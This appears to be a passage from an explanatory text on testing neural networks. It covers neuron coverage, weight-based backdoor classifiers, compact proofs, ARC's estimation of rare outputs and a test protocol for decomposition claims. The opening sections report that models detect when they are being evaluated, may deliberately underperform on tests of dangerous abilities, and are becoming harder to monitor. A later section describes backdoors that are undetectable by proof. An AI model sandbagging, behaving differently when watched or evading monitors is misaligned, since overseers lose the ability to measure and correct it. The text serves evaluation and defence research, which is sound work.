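Random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model that passes 10,000 tests could still fail on about 3 in 10,000 inputs. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would fail about 300 times a day.

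A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers realise, and that a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

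Testers can look for such suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is getting weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested unreleased models and concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, whereas the previous best was about six minutes.

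A model's weights are the same during a test and in ordinary use, which makes them attractive evidence. But many of the methods in earlier sections also run the model on sample text, so they would miss a mechanism that operates only when the model classifies a situation as real. Only methods that don't rely on sample inputs avoid this problem, though they have other difficulties.

### Coverage criteria

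Software engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, because tests can't reveal an error in a line that never runs. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. If a network has four neurons, and one input activates the first two while another activates the second and third, coverage is 75%.

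DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same job and uses gradient ascent to adjust an input, to try to make the networks disagree and to activate a neuron that no earlier test had activated. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the test doesn't need a known right answer. DeepXplore found thousands of errors across 15 networks, including image classifiers and networks that steer cars.

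These errors were real, but coverage may not be what found them, because the search also looked directly for disagreement. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs in it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests specifically to increase coverage, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural.

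Test coverage means less for an ordinary neural network than for software because almost every weight takes part in processing every input, so few weights go unused. Errors come from combinations of neurons. Suppose a network fails only when neurons A and B are both active. One test that activates A and another that activates B would cover both neurons without revealing the failure. Covering every pair would help, and one MLP block in the small language model of Braun and colleagues has only about 4.7 million pairs of neurons. But testing pairs would miss failures that need three active neurons.

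Neuron coverage also depends on an arbitrary scale. Suppose the activation threshold is 0.5 and a ReLU neuron's highest activation on the test inputs is 0.4. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights raises that maximum to 0.8, so the neuron now counts as covered, although the network computes the same function. Counting the subcomponents needed on at least one test input would avoid this dependence on scale, but researchers would still have to show that the count predicts faults.

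### Classifiers that read weights

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a phrase or a small image patch, that makes a model misbehave. Searching for an unknown trigger by trying inputs is close to hopeless if the trigger is a long phrase. The alternative is to train a classifier on the weights themselves:

1. Train many models, some with a backdoor and some without.
2. Convert each model's weights into a list of numbers of fixed length.
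3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Apply it to models that it has not seen.

The second step has to account for the reordering of neurons. Some methods sort the weights or align the neurons, and others use only statistics that don't depend on the neurons' order, such as each layer's mean and variance.

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained 120,000 small image classifiers and predicted each one's accuracy from simple statistics of its weights. The predictions explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy among new networks of the same kind. The predictors could also rank networks by accuracy when they were trained on other datasets or had other architectures, though ranking is easier than predicting a value.

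In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a linear classifier trained on models' weights detected backdoors well on many public benchmarks, once they had prepared the weights. This preparation included subtracting the weights of a reference model, which leaves a difference much like a task vector. The subtraction removes most of what the models have in common and makes traces of the backdoor easier to detect.

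These benchmarks supply many example models made by the same procedure as the test models. But a new model may have a different architecture, a different training history and a kind of trigger that the classifier's makers never considered. Caution is warranted because, in the resetting experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, a weight statistic that tracked quality in normally trained networks failed once they altered the networks in an unusual way. And nobody can produce thousands of labelled versions of a model that costs many millions of dollars to train.

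When backdoors are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can also be false. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of backdoored models, wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and screens 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. It flags 95 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. The alarms are still useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, for one simple kind of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Under the standard cryptographic assumption used in the proof, this rules out an efficient test that catches backdoors in every kind of network. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that arise by accident or through ordinary training on poisoned data.

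### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tried. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, but there are usually too many to do this. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the network to shorten the proof.

They studied one-layer transformers, without MLP blocks, that pick the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Examining the weights suggests an explanation, which is that the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof turns each half of this explanation into a bound. In simplified form, suppose the weights guarantee that the largest number always receives at least 90% of the attention. Suppose also that copying it gives the right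 answer a lead of at least 10 over every other answer, while full attention to any other number could reduce that lead by at most 20. The lead is then at least

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7,

so the model answers correctly on every list that meets these conditions. Checking such conditions mostly means comparing pairs of numbers, and there are only 4,096 pairs.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave better guarantees for a given proof length. The length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore test the explanation behind it. A wrong explanation can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one, because the proof checks every bound against the weights.

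*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) used this test to compare explanations of small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. A new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about 30% of the time needed to try every input. Explanations from earlier studies gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55%, either the new explanation is incomplete or the proof is too wasteful to confirm it.

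The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger models is the part of each matrix that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift an answer by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for a shift of 10. Such allowances accumulate from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify them as a key challenge.

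### Estimating average behaviour from the weights

If we accept an estimate instead of a guarantee, we can use the typical shift of 1. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, is developing methods that work this way. It aims to estimate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than sampling can with the same computation.

A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without sampling. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ is also normally distributed with mean 0, and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The average of ReLU over a normal distribution centred at zero is about 0.399 times the standard deviation, which gives 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling would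 take about 21,000 inputs to reach a typical error of 1%.

With more layers, the estimate must account for how neurons vary together. Suppose two first-layer neurons, with outputs a and b, both compute ReLU(x₁), and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(a − b). Because a and b are always equal, the result is always zero, but treating them as independent gives an estimated average of about 0.33. Including their covariance makes the variance of a − b zero, which makes the estimate exact.

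Covariances are not always enough. The output of ReLU(−a) is also always zero, because a is never negative. But if we know only the mean and variance of a and assume a bell curve, the estimate is 0.086. Correcting it requires knowing that the distribution of a is lopsided. Cumulants are statistics that supply such information in stages. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, including those that involve three or more neurons jointly.

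Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass these statistics through a whole network:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are all zero apart from the variances.
2. At each weight matrix, compute the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights.
3. At each nonlinear function, approximate the function by polynomials and use these to estimate the cumulants of its outputs.
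4. After the last layer, read off the estimated mean.

The researcher chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. For a network with n neurons per layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K once n is large. With K = 3, doubling the width reduces the squared error eightfold. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons form a table of 16.8 million entries, but Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that makes the calculation about n times faster.

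Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for networks of fixed depth with random weights and for small enough target errors, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they were less efficient than sampling when K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the paper notes that its unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

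The results for rare events matter most for testing. If an event has probability p, an estimate from N samples has a typical relative error of 1/√(pN). For an event 100 times rarer than 1 in N, this is 1,000%, which is worse than guessing that the event never happens. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their networks so that the output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695 (about two in a million) with a relative error below 30%.

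### From random networks to trained ones

These networks were untrained. In a wide random network, the higher-order cumulants shrink predictably, so leaving them out causes little error. Training can make one particular high-order combination important, and nothing in the algorithm would make it track that combination. The Alignment Research Center expects to need an extra description of the trained network's structure, which it calls "advice" and would update at each step of training.

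Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what such a description could do. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If we know they are independent, we can estimate the probability of the catastrophe as 10⁻¹⁸ from a few million samples, where direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. But if the same mechanism causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

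Checking parts of a network separately is not enough. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses inspecting a model one neuron at a time, on the grounds that no single neuron can be deceptive. This would fail because deception, like other cognition, depends on how the parts interact.

The group's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture, an algorithm with a short enough explanation of the weights can match the accuracy of sampling. The algorithm may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a function of n bits returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried, and a rough analysis of its structure predicts 0. Sampling estimates the average output as 1. The algorithm must return 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n, unless an explanation shows why the other outputs should also be 1. This rule protects against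 a model that behaves well only on the inputs people try, but it makes the estimate badly wrong whenever the explanation is missing.

There is still little evidence from trained networks. The 2025 post reports substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, includes one with 432 parameters. The group would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of sampling on that model. In its earlier work on rare outputs of small language models, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the models' internals did beat plain sampling. The best of those methods still ran the model, but focused on inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrected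 for the resulting bias.

Even with good explanations, the estimate would also need a model of the inputs, because real questions to a chatbot don't follow a known formula. Most cryptographers also believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, no analysis of the finished weights would help. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to record structure as training creates it.

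### A protocol for one claim

Much of parameter decomposition rests on claims that some parameters are not needed for a task, and testers can check such a claim with present methods. Suppose a decomposition marks 300 subcomponents as unneeded for closing quoted strings in Python code. A test could run as follows:

1. State the claim with numbers. For example, multiplying each of the 300 subcomponents by any value from 0 to 1 keeps the average KL divergence on the task below 0.05, and the divergence on at least 99% of prompts below 0.5. Fix these limits and the amount of searching in advance.
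2. Collect 2,000 prompts and divide them in half. Keep some kinds of prompt, such as strings that contain other quotation marks, entirely in the held-out half.
3. On the held-out prompts, scale all 300 subcomponents down together from 1 to 0 in steps. Then try 1,000 sets of independent random masks.
4. On the other half, follow the gradient from 20 random starts to find the most damaging masks. Each mask must apply to all the prompts at once. Measure the damage that these masks do on the held-out half.
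5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 99 random sets of 300 subcomponents from the same matrices, with similar sizes and similar activity on general text. Repeat them once more with a set already known to matter for the task.
6. Choose an edit to some of the 300 that should change a different behaviour. Write down the expected change, make the edit, and measure both behaviours.

The limit on individual prompts matters because an average can hide failures. If the divergence is 2 on 2% of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.04.

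Step 3 scales the subcomponents together because independent random masks almost never remove most of a large set, and removing subcomponents one at a time would miss their interactions. Step 4 is needed because an explanation can hold under random masks but fail under adversarial ones, as the six-piece explanation of "her" did.

The tester must also remove exactly what the claim covers. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits in two ways. One kept only the connections that the search selected, and the other kept every outgoing connection of any part with at least one selected connection. The looser test raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In joint-parameter analysis, the equivalent mistake would be to leave in a remainder that can compensate for the removed subcomponents.

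Step 5 includes a set known to matter because a test that never detects damage would pass every claim. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check when they found no difference between the mechanisms a model uses to copy common and rare tokens. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed by ablation in six of them that the rules used different parts, and showed that their method detected the difference. They also calculated that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

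Comparing the claimed set with matched random sets tests whether the decomposition's choice was informative. If the claimed set and 99 random sets were all equally good choices, there would be a 1% chance that the claimed set did the least damage. Running an adversarial search on every set may take too much compute in a large model. Using only 19 random sets requires fewer searches but raises that chance to 5%.

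| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Any mask breaks a limit on the held-out prompts | The claim is false |
| The set known to matter also passes | The test is too weak to support any conclusion |
| The claimed set and most random sets pass | The claim survives, but the task tolerates the loss of almost any such set |
| The claimed set passes and most random sets fail | The claim survives, and the decomposition identified something specific |
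| The edit does not change the other behaviour as predicted | The account of what these subcomponents do is wrong, even if the task does not need them |

A pass would justify removing the 300 subcomponents from a copy of the model used only for this task, on inputs like those in the test, and leaving them out of an explanation of how the model does the task, at the stated level of accuracy. A pass means that the adversarial search found no counterexample within its limited budget, and a longer search might find one.

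Passing the test would not show that the 300 subcomponents play no part in the task. They may contain a backup copy of a mechanism, or they may contain the copy in use while the backup is elsewhere. For the same reason, two sets that pass separately may not pass together, so a claim about the combined set needs its own test.

A pass also would not make it safe to change these parameters in other ways. A weight of zero passes any removal test, but raising it to 5 could ruin the output. Further training could bring the 300 subcomponents into use, so the new model would need its own test. And if the model closes strings differently when it classifies an input as a likely test, all six steps will have measured only its behaviour on such inputs.
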